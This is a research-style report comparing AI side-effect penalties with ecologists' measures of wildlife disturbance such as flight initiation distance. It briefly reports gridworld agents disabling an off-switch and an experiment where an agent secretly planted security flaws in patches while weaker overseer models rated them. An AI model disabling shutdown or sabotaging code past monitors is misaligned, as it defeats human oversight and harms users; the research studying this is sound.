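# Using measures of wildlife disturbance to set side-effect penalties for AI

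## What side-effect penalties and wildlife disturbance are

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes something its task did not require it to change. Wildlife disturbance is human or machine activity that changes an animal's behaviour or physiology. Researchers have tested side-effect penalties mostly in small simulated worlds, while ecologists have spent decades in the field recording how birds, fish and mammals respond when a walker, boat or drone comes near. This report considers the two subjects together because side-effect penalties lack measured quantities, which the ecologists' records could supply.

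### The vase and the penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, so it will probably knock the vase over because the straight path is quicker.

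Researchers describe such cases using terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a running score. The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here the robot. A *state* describes the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as stepping left. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Effects that the reward leaves out, such as a broken vase, do not count in that search.

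If the designer added a penalty for breaking the vase, the robot might still ruin many other things in the room. Amodei and colleagues mention shorted sockets and damaged walls as examples that a designer might not think of. They suggest penalising change to the environment in general. They reason that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good.

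A flat ban on irreversible changes would go too far, though. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking the vase if it takes slightly longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban would forbid both, whereas a large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty.

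Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the published proposals. In words and symbols it is:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The designer has to specify three parts. The *baseline* is the state, or the course of events, that counts as zero side effect. It might be the room as the robot found it, or the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing, and the choice matters a good deal when other people are also moving things. The *deviation measure*, d, turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a single number, and choosing it means deciding which differences count. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan can be either a constant feature of the room or a constant source of change, depending on how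 the designer describes the state. The *penalty weight*, λ (lambda), sets how much to subtract from the task reward for each unit of deviation. It generally also has to convert units, because the task reward and the deviation may be measured in different ones.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of units matters. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for crossing the room and loses 0.1 for every step. The path through the vase takes 10 steps and the way round takes 14, so the totals are 9.0 and 8.6, and the robot gains 0.4 by breaking the vase. If the designer counts broken objects and applies the same penalty to each, any λ above 0.4 sends the robot round. Suppose the same robot can also earn 10 points for making an omelette that needs three eggs, ignoring cooking time. It will cook only if λ is below about 3.3, so any λ between 0.4 and 3.3 gives the behaviour we want. If the designer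 instead weighs the debris, and the vase weighs 2,000 grams and each egg 60, the workable range is from 0.0002 to about 0.056. Worse, the penalty for three eggs falls from three times the penalty for the vase to less than a tenth of it, and the formula gives no reason to prefer counting over weighing.

Lindner and colleagues give an example of how weighing side effects can go badly wrong. An AI system runs a chemical plant, with a reward for output and a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Some possible waste products are toxic, while others, such as oxygen, are harmless. The penalty pushes the system towards whichever reaction produces the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic. No value of λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of a toxic release.

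The better-known deviation measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, measure what the agent could still achieve after an action rather than raw physical change. Neither is tied to observed damage. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds, tiny maps made of squares, which they call simplistic but adequate as a proof of concept. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark with more complex simulated levels, reports side effects as a share of the most that could occur in each level, so a score of 0.3 can't be translated into injury or loss. Its results also show a trade-off between task performance and safety, and no single penalty weight is clearly the best.

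Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the gridworld study, thinks that even a cleverer formula would probably need some information about what people or animals value. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she discussed the example of a robot that tips a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if it was special water that somebody needed, even though the robot makes the same movement in both cases. She was not sure how much she liked the example, but she agreed with its conclusion that a value-neutral impact measure is unlikely to be useful.

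### Disturbance, response and harm

Ecologists have argued for years about a similar distinction, between a change and a change that matters. Beale's (2004) doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *The effects of human disturbance on breeding and foraging birds*, adopts a definition by the biologist I. C. T. Nisbet, under which people disturb wildlife whenever something they do changes at least one animal's behavior or physiology at the time. This definition is broad enough to include a walker who makes a gull stop feeding for a second to look up, though this may do the gull no harm.

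In *The Behavioral Ecology of Disturbance Responses*, Beale (2007) separates disturbance *effects*, which are any measurable changes in the animal, from disturbance *impacts*, which are changes that do real damage to conservation or welfare. Because "effect" is easily confused with "side effect", the rest of this report uses *response* for an effect and *harm* for an impact, meaning a loss of survival, breeding success or welfare.

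An animal's visible response to disturbance should be distinguished from the harm it suffers. For example, an animal that hears a single loud noise while feeding might leave and return once the threat has passed. Its response is obvious, but the harm is probably no greater than it meets on an ordinary day. Another animal might live where the noise is frequent. It would lose too much feeding time if it left every time, so it stays, constantly ready to run, and may suffer chronic stress. An observer who recorded only departures would wrongly conclude that the first animal was harmed more.

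The same mistake is possible when comparing species. Beale describes an example from Gill and colleagues in which more dabbling ducks than diving ducks leave a lake where people shoot. The dabbling ducks may leave because more of the nearby ponds suit them, while the diving ducks may stay, exposed to the guns, because they have nowhere else to go. The usual conclusion that shooting affects dabbling ducks more may therefore be wrong.

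Animals can also respond to disturbance without suffering much harm. Woodlarks avoid heathland that gets many visitors, so fewer pairs breed there, but a study that Beale cites found that those pairs had less competition and raised more young each. The disturbed heaths produced about as many fledglings in total as the undisturbed ones. Conversely, disturbance can harm animals that show hardly any response. In Beale's own fieldwork on Scottish sea cliffs, exposure to people was the largest factor explaining nesting success in kittiwakes and guillemots, two seabirds that seem to take little notice of visitors.

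Whether something is a harm and how serious it is are separate questions. Beale doubts that a 9% fall in the kittiwakes' breeding success would affect the population much, since winter deaths usually matter more in long-lived birds. The lost chicks still count as harm under the definition above, but a reserve manager who cares about population size would weigh them very differently from someone who cares about each bird.

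### Why anyone would join the two

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that side effects are a proxy too. People want to avoid damage to somebody's interests, and if everyone likes a side effect there is no need to prevent it. A side effect is therefore a proxy for what the designer cares about in roughly the way that an animal's response is a proxy for harm. Ecologists can sometimes check their proxy by counting the chicks that fledged or recording a heart rate, to find out whether the response they measured in the spring had anything to do with the losses in the summer. Researchers have no comparable way to check whether breaking a vase in a gridworld harms anyone.

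Ecology also has field procedures whose logic is already close to that of the penalty formula. Pham, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Wildlife Response to Biomimetic and Conventional Underwater Vehicles*, drove two underwater robots over a Caribbean reef, one with thrusters and the other built like a sea turtle, and filmed the fish with fixed cameras. For every pass they calculated

Δ = x(middle) − ½ [x(start) + x(end)]

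where x is a quantity such as the number of fish in view, and start, middle and end are stretches of the robot's run. The average of the two ends serves as a baseline and Δ is a deviation from it, in fish. The thruster robot made the count drop by about 3.1 and the turtle by about 2.6, on days when the cameras normally showed 10 to 15. The difference between the robots was too small to be statistically significant.

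The third thing this research offers is a record of measures that failed, and the same reef work includes an example. An earlier study, *Measuring and Minimizing Disturbance of Marine Animals to Underwater Vehicles* (Cai, Jezequel and colleagues, 2025), measured how far each fish was from the coral head where it could hide. At all three reefs analysed, the fish moved closer to shelter when a vehicle passed, while the number in view did not change significantly. At another reef off the same island, Pham and colleagues found that the fish count fell instead, while distance to shelter showed no notable trend because many fish fled upwards and away from the reef. A penalty based on shelter distance would therefore have been close to zero at the later site, even though the fish were visibly frightened, and one based on fish counts would have missed most of the response at the earlier sites.

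Both teams measured only the fish's responses. They worried that a robot that scares fish will miscount them, and they did not study whether the fish were any worse off the next day. Measuring disturbance also does not determine the penalty weight. A designer who knows that a drone scares 40 gulls into the air per flight still has to decide how much footage would justify disturbing them.

### Two uses for the measurements

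One possible use is to protect animals from real machines. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (2024) cites research on robot lawnmowers that in extreme cases severely injure hedgehogs. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025), which examines online posts about animals and autonomous machines, reports robot dogs that distress animals by moving suddenly, and a hunting attorney's warning that the law may treat drone use as harassment of wildlife. Because the penalty would cover the same kinds of animals that ecologists have studied, some of their measurements may carry over directly. Land managers already use one of these, flight initiation distance, which is the distance between an approaching threat and an animal when the animal begins to flee. The US Forest Service's *Flight Initiation Distance Buffers* offers such distances as a general guide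 to how far trails should be from critical wildlife areas.

The other use is to copy the method for parties that are not wild animals, such as the owner of a database that a software agent edits or the people who share an office with a robot. Evaluators already grade software agents on changes outside their task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, flag any attempt to write to an app that the user's task did not call for, whether or not the write succeeds. This counts the attempts but doesn't estimate how much each one harms anybody. Evidence that a drone should keep 100 metres from a giraffe supports the first use but is of very little help with this one, because the distance doesn't carry over. A designer might still borrow the procedure, which is to expose the affected party to the activity in a standard way, compare its response with a quiet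 period, and then check whether the response predicts a loss.

### What has already been published

Little work connects the two fields, and much of the argument for connecting them is inference from research done for other reasons. No published paper appears to propose basing a side-effect penalty on measures of wildlife disturbance, and searches of preprints and the open web found none. It is harder to rule out a proposal on the discussion forums where researchers also debate these penalties.

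The closest work comes from robotics. *CineWild* (Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a drone that films animals. The controller minimises the sum of a cost for poor framing and an "ethical" cost that rises when the drone comes close enough for its noise to disturb the animal, enters the animal's field of view or moves jerkily. Pueyo and colleagues took the reasons for each ethical term from studies of wildlife disturbance. In the general formula, filming is the task and the ethical cost is the penalty. But the cost depends on where the drone is and how it flies, not on how the animal responds. The distances in the simulations are also illustrative, and smaller than those from the field, where giraffes react to drones lower than 60 metres and closer than 100 metres horizontally. The related work discussed in the paper covers wildlife monitoring and drone filming,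 but not side-effect penalties.

Other engineers have come about as close. *Some Problems of Deployment and Navigation of Civilian Aerial Drones* (2021) has a chapter on reducing the visual disturbance from a drone that monitors wildlife at close range. Cai and colleagues propose that an underwater vehicle should stay outside the flight initiation distance they estimate for the fish, but none of their ten references concerns side effects in AI. The survey of AI side effects by Lindner and colleagues cites no study of wildlife.

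*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. The title could mislead, because those models belong to a different branch of ecology from the field measurement of how an animal reacts when something approaches it.

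## How existing AI penalties calculate a side effect

Researchers proposed four influential deviation measures between 2017 and 2020, and a 2026 method builds on one of them. A designer can choose among several baselines, which cause problems of their own, but the measures are easiest to follow with the simplest baseline, in which the agent does nothing.

### The distance between two worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that would restrain even a very powerful AI. Anything such a system does will move some atoms, so the penalty has to ignore most changes. They propose a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they treat two worlds as the same if every variable on the list matches. The AI then estimates how likely each combination of values, V, would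 be with the AI switched on and with it never switched on. The penalty is the largest gap between the two:

R = max over V of | P(V given AI on) − P(V given AI off) |

Suppose the list has only one variable, whether the stock exchange closes up or down. If the chance of "up" is 0.5 without the AI and 0.8 with it, R is 0.3, and the AI's total score is its task score minus λ × 0.3.

Basing the penalty on probabilities helps with chaotic effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. The result matters a great deal, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so its choice of breakfast hardly changes the probability of either result, and the penalty stays small.

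Armstrong and Levinstein think that constraining a superintelligent AI would require a list of millions if not billions of variables. The AI only estimates these variables, so nobody has to measure them precisely. But R is the largest gap between an outcome's probability with the AI and without it, so it can miss a large change spread over many outcomes. Suppose the world without the AI has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and the AI replaces them with 1,000 different, equally likely ones. No single probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001 even though every outcome is new. Extra variables make this worse by dividing the same probability among more outcomes. Adding up the gaps would catch the change. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work, but they tested none of them.

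They also doubt that a designer could safely find λ by trial and error. The designer could start with a λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But a million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. There may even be no safe value, since the mere news that the AI had acted could change the world a good deal.

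### Relative reachability

The later measures avoid listing variables and ask what the agent could still do. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there by the best route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. (If the route involves chance, they take the average.) With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. With γ = 1, every state the agent can get to counts as 1 and every other state as 0. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

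d = (1 / number of states) × Σ max( reachability from baseline − reachability from actual state, 0 )

Suppose a room has four states: the robot stands on the left or the right, and the vase is whole or broken. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken. With γ = 1, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and dividing by four gives 0.5.

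A simpler measure would depend only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to avoid breaking more. Relative reachability does distinguish the two cases, but each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty. In a room with many vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two, 0.875 for three, and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. The first vase therefore adds about as much to the penalty as the other ninety-nine together, which probably doesn't match how their owner would value them.

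Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can take a quick route, pushing the box into a corner where it stays for good, or a slightly longer route, pushing it aside. Both pushes are irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. With the simple measure, the agent took the quick route every time. Relative reachability and attainable utility, described next, both led to nearly perfect behaviour.

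These results depended on a well-chosen penalty weight. For each penalty and each gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer has no such measure outside a test. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which they say isn't tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld.

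### Attainable utility preservation

Armstrong and Levinstein briefly suggested another test of low impact: take a large set of possible goals and check that the AI makes little difference to any of them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a similar idea into attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't asked to pursue. For each goal i, Q_i(a) is the total reward the agent could collect on that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes:

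penalty(a) = Σ | Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing) |

Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 4 and 5 after the agent does nothing, and 3 and 5 after it takes the action. The penalty is |3 − 4| + |5 − 5| = 1. Turner and his co-authors then divide by the total value after doing nothing (4 + 5 = 9), so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty is 1/9, or about 0.11. With their default λ of 0.67, it reduces the agent's reward by about 0.07, in gridworlds where reaching the goal usually gives a reward of 1.

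AUP also penalises gains. If the action had raised the first goal from 4 to 5, the penalty would still be 1. An agent about to be switched off could achieve more by disabling the switch, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues found this in tests that used doing nothing as the baseline. Agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted any change. The researchers add that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making improvements people want.

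The experiments used random auxiliary goals, and five were enough to prevent side effects in the box gridworld. Turner and colleagues attribute this to correlation between goals. Broken factory equipment makes it harder to make many different products, so a penalty based on almost any set of goals will detect the damage. They ran AUP in five gridworlds, in which the agent might push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. A version that could predict nine steps ahead passed all five tests. A version that compared outcomes only one step ahead failed just the off-switch test, because most of the effect came later. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests.

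Scaling makes λ easier to interpret, at least in these gridworlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer make any progress on the auxiliary goals. The unscaled penalty then equals the quantity it is divided by, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter: we may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they add a bonus for the future tasks that remain possible:

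bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^N_i

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, N_i is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D equals 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally probable.

Used alone, this bonus leads the agent to meddle. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a plate of sushi travels along a belt towards a customer who will eat it. Eaten sushi can't feature in any future task, so the agent takes the plate away. To prevent this, the researchers replace N_i with the larger of two numbers: the steps the task would take from the actual state, and the steps it would take if the agent had done nothing. The agent then earns nothing extra by making a task easier than it would have been.

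For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a task would take two steps after doing nothing but takes five after the agent's action. The task then contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, instead of 0.9², or 0.81. Relative reachability would subtract the difference, 0.22, for that state. The two methods therefore create the same incentives in worlds without chance.

The hardest tests of the future-task method were puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls on the way. With two boxes, an agent with no bonus trapped both, as did one rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state. The exact future-task method trapped neither. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and a neural network that approximated the bonus still trapped an average of 1.04 boxes per episode. The researchers set β to the highest value that still let the agent finish its task or,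 with the network, earn 90% of the reward. This rule doesn't require a hidden measure of the right behaviour, but it also doesn't account for how bad a trapped box is.

### The 2020 test in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP from gridworlds with dozens of states to SafeLife levels with billions. The levels follow Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. While doing so, it can easily damage green patterns, which don't affect its reward.

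*SafeLife 1.0* defines a side-effect score that the agent never receives. The score compares the green cells at the end of a run with those in a simulation without the agent, and measures the least effort needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, and destroying it adds 1.

Random auxiliary goals would take far too long to learn in worlds this large. Turner and his co-authors instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how to raise it and then 3.9 million on the task itself, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. On the four tasks, AUP compared as follows with an agent that had no penalty:

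| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A much cruder penalty, which roughly counted the cells that had changed, caused fewer side effects than AUP on the removal task and on the building task with more green cells. It earned less reward, and where cells appeared at random it usually earned none. It worked in the still levels because, when nothing else moves, a count of changed cells is close to the hidden score. AUP did better when the world changed by itself.

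The researchers were puzzled that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what had happened in the gridworlds. A final penalty weight (λ) of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving altogether. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, so the figures in the table don't show how AUP would perform on new levels.

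### Adjusting the penalty weight from observed violations

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP but changes two parts of it. Overseers replace the Q-values, and a cautious fallback replaces doing nothing. An overseer can be any function that gives an action a number, including a small language model that rates a proposal out of ten. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's rating of an action differs from its rating of the fallback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty.

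The penalty weight also changes as the agent works. After each step, somebody or something reports a loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case. The designer chooses a target rate α and a step size η, and the weight follows the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

With η = 0.3 and a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.27 and a clean step lowers it by 0.03. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so λ holds steady when one step in ten goes wrong. The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a way of controlling error rates without assumptions about what situations will arise. Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps

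violation rate ≤ α + [ (λ_safe − λ_start) / η + 1 ] / T

where λ_safe is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ_safe is 3 and λ starts at 0, the extra term after 300 steps is 11/300, so a 10% target guarantees a rate of at most about 13.7%. The term shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The proof assumes that the fallback never causes a loss, that the overseers rate every other action at least slightly differently from it, and that the loss is observed correctly after each step. The proof holds even if the overseers are poor judges. If their ratings barely distinguish harmful actions from the fallback, λ has to rise further, and the agent gives up more useful work. Delayed reports only slow the convergence, and random errors average out, but consistent errors persist. For example, if observers miss half of all violations, the rule can hold the observed rate at 10%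 while the true rate settles near 20%.

The main experiment used 300 real software issues. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers rated each patch after seeing only four random files from the project. The least thorough patch was the fallback.

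| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates follow the targets closely, but the overseers contributed less than one might expect. By the figures in the table, a weighted coin that picked the most thorough patch 17.6% of the time and the fallback otherwise would accept about 9.7% flawed patches and solve 15.0% of the issues, against 15.3% for the calibrated method. The method's advantage over such a coin is at most about 1.2 percentage points at any target. But the method does adapt well. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, with a 5% target,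 it accepted 6.1% flawed patches in that phase, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold accepted 18.2%.

The method was also tested on text games with moral choices. In one game, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a 10% target reduced them from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

A smaller experiment compares the method with AUP at a fixed weight. An agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight simulated species, whose numbers rise in summer and fall in winter. The simulation uses no field data. A violation is any step into an occupied cell. At nearly equal violation rates, 22.9% for the calibrated agent and 22.5% for AUP, the calibrated agent earned more reward, 70 against 62. Harm was also measured in sample runs of 70 steps, by counting the animals in each cell the agent entered. The calibrated agent did less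 harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when it was less cautious and explored. Over the two runs together it did slightly more harm, 116 against 107. The target limits how often the agent does harm, and a step into a crowded cell counts the same as a step into a cell with one animal.

A target rate also allows some failures, because λ falls a little after every step without one, until another occurs. This may be acceptable for minor disturbance, but Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

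### What the designer still has to supply

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) call the formalisation of low impact "elusive". Much of the difficulty lies in choices that the formulas leave open, beginning with which states or goals count. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, and the future-task method gives every future task the same probability. If the designer in the vase example also records whether a whole vase holds flowers, which the robot can add or remove, the number of states rises from four to six. The robot can still reach only two of them after breaking the vase, so the penalty for the same action rises from 0.5 to 4/6, or about 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback, which would add the missing information about what people value. The question of what to count also arises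 with AUP's auxiliary goals and Overman and Bayati's overseers.

Observation is harder in an open world. A gridworld agent knows the complete state, and the SafeLife score relies on a simulator that can replay the level without the agent. A drone over a marsh has neither complete knowledge nor such a simulator. If its camera can't see a nest, the penalty can't include changes to that nest. Reachability has a further problem. *SafeLife 1.0* points out that in worlds with random events, nearly every state the agent visits is unique, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agent can return to one. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet evaluated AUP where the agent sees only part of the world, and that distant effects might not show up in the auxiliary values. Calibration needs less information about the whole world, but somebody still has to notice each violation.

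Even a perfectly observed penalty has no obvious unit. The action that lowered one auxiliary goal from 4 to 3 receives a penalty of 1 before scaling, 0.11 after the 2019 scaling, and 0.5 in the SafeLife version, which divides by the number of goals. None of these numbers corresponds to an injury, an hour of lost feeding or a sum of money. Designers have therefore chosen λ by trying values until the agent behaved acceptably. Overman and Bayati replace that search with a target such as "no more than 5% violations", which is much easier to understand, provided the designer can define a violation and record violations when they happen.

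## Measuring the distance at which animals flee

Ecologists most often report disturbance as flight initiation distance (FID). Unlike side-effect penalties, FID has a physical unit, and an observer can measure it by pacing or with a rangefinder. But it varies a great deal even within a species, so anyone who uses a published figure needs to know the conditions under which it was measured.

### Why animals wait before fleeing

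An animal that fled from every distant figure would waste energy and feeding time. In 1986 the biologists R. C. Ydenberg and L. M. Dill proposed that it should stay until the risk of remaining equals the loss from leaving, which consists of the food it abandons and the energy it spends escaping. The risk rises as the threat comes closer, and the flight initiation distance (FID) is the distance at which the risk equals the loss.

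As a made-up example, suppose that an animal's expected harm from staying is 600 divided by the threat's distance in metres, and that its loss from leaving is 10 in the same units. At 100 metres the expected harm is 6, so the animal keeps feeding. At 60 metres it reaches 10, and the animal flees. If the food were twice as good, the loss from leaving would be 20, and the animal would wait until the threat was 30 metres away. If instead the food stayed the same but a nearby burrow halved the expected harm at every distance, the animal would also flee at 30 metres. An observer would record the same FID in both cases, although the animal with better food is taking a bigger risk to eat and the one near a burrow is safer than before.

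Real animals behave in roughly this way. Frid and Dill (2002), in *Human-caused Disturbance Stimuli as a Form of Predation Risk*, cite studies in which woodchucks near a burrow and grey squirrels near a tree had shorter FIDs than those farther from safety. They extended the reasoning to people, cars and aircraft. Their *risk-disturbance hypothesis* is that animals respond to human disturbance by the same rules they use for predators, even if the disturbance is harmless.

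One objection is that aircraft are too recent for animals to have evolved a response to them. Frid and Dill reply that prey react to general signs of danger, such as loud noises and objects that approach quickly. In Dill's experiments, small fish called zebra danios fled from a live bass, a model of a predator and a film of a growing black dot. In each case they fled when the object's apparent size was growing at a certain rate. Another objection is that animals should learn to ignore harmless visitors. They often do so only in part, probably because losing a meal by fleeing unnecessarily is less serious than being killed by a predator they failed to flee.

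Frid and Dill compared several predictions with published studies, which they chose as illustrations, not at random. Animals generally fled more readily when the threat came straight at them, when they were far from a refuge and when they had little to lose by fleeing. Chamois, for example, were reluctant to flee through deep snow. The evidence on the threat's speed and the number of people was mixed. For instance, joggers disturbed snowy plovers less than walkers did.

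The theory predicts the direction of such differences much better than their size. *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses*, which examines escape models for use with fast vehicles, could not derive numerical predictions from the economic models because nobody knows how much fitness an animal gains by delaying its escape for a few seconds. For the same reason, a designer can't use an FID to calculate how much a disturbance harmed the animal.

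### The field protocol

Samia and Blumstein (2015), in *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush*, describe a protocol that observers followed for 178 bird species in the United States and Australia:

1. Choose a bird that is feeding, roosting or preening. Leave out birds that are nesting or already alert.
2. Drop a marker at the starting point and walk straight towards the bird at 0.5 metres per second.
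3. Drop a second marker when the bird first turns towards the walker. This gives the *alert distance*.
4. Drop a third marker when the bird begins to flee. This gives the FID.
5. Measure the distances to the nearest 0.1 metre.

The observers practised keeping a constant speed and moved between locations so that they would rarely approach the same bird twice. Leaving out nesting birds also keeps the decision to flee simpler, because a parent's escape affects its young too, as *Should I stay, or should I go* points out.

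Other researchers follow the same procedure but walk at different speeds. In *Species' urbanization time but not present urban tolerance predicts avian fear responses*, the observer walked through parks in Prague at about 1 metre per second. Collop, Stillman and colleagues (2016), in *Variability in the area, energy and time costs of wintering waders*, walked over soft mud at about 0.7 metres per second. Husby (2025), in *Recommendations on How to Use Flight Initiation Distance Data in Birds*, approached at 0.2 metres per second, stopping now and then like a birdwatcher. The walker's gaze can also matter. In a study that Samia and Blumstein cite, magpies fled earlier from people who looked straight at them.

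In Samia and Blumstein's own data, 140 of the 178 species fled soon after noticing the walker, significantly earlier than chance would predict, and only four fled significantly later. They suggest that watching an approaching person already disadvantages a bird, because it can't feed properly while it does so. They conclude that managers who want to prevent disturbance should keep people outside the alert distance, which is longer than the FID. But a bird raising its head is much harder to see than one taking off.

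### What changes the distance

The walker's starting distance affects the result. *Phi Index* cites a study of 63 Australian bird species, most of which had longer FIDs when the walker started farther away. This is partly because someone who starts 40 metres from a bird can't record an FID of 60 metres. Starting far away removes that limit, and Collop and colleagues chose birds at least 200 metres beyond the distance at which they expected the birds to fly.

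Birds in a larger flock could flee earlier, because more of them are watching for threats, or later, because each bird is less likely to be caught. *Contagious fear* reports that sociable birds in eight European countries fled earlier in larger flocks, while *Fear in urban landscapes* reports that tropical city birds fled later in larger flocks of their own species. A designer therefore can't correct for flock size with one general rule.

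Larger species tend to flee from walkers at greater distances, with many exceptions. Among the dabbling ducks and the diving ducks that Husby approached in Norway, the smallest species had the longest FIDs. In *Water body type and group size affect the flight initiation distance*, researchers approached Norwegian waterbirds by boat and found that body mass did not help explain the results. The birds fled at an average of 192 metres on lakes and 123 metres on rivers.

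The type of threat often matters more than its size or noise. For *Flight initiation by Ferruginous Hawks depends on disturbance type*, Nordell, Wellicome and Bayne (2017) approached the nests of this threatened bird of prey on the Canadian prairies, first by road and then on foot. The hawks often see vehicles, and people on foot used to shoot them. At a given distance, a hawk was nearly four times as likely to take flight from someone walking as from a vehicle on a highway, and over five times as likely when somebody got out of the vehicle.

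Husby also found that diving ducks fled earlier from canoes and sailboats than from walkers, and that mallards and goldeneyes let a drone come closer than a person. Oystercatchers fled earlier from a walker with a leashed dog than from a walker without one, but ducks did the opposite. Dabbling ducks fled earlier from one researcher than from two, possibly because duck hunters usually come alone.

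Hunting may also explain large differences within a species. *Disturbance Distances Review* (Goodship and Furness, 2022) describes goosanders, which are fish-eating ducks, coming within a few metres of people at a Glasgow nature reserve where visitors feed them. On salmon rivers such as the Tweed, where people shoot goosanders to protect fish, the birds fly off at once when somebody appears over 100 metres away. These are Furness's observations and not a controlled comparison, but a single flight distance for the species would be wrong in at least one of the two places.

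### Ten wader species on the Wash

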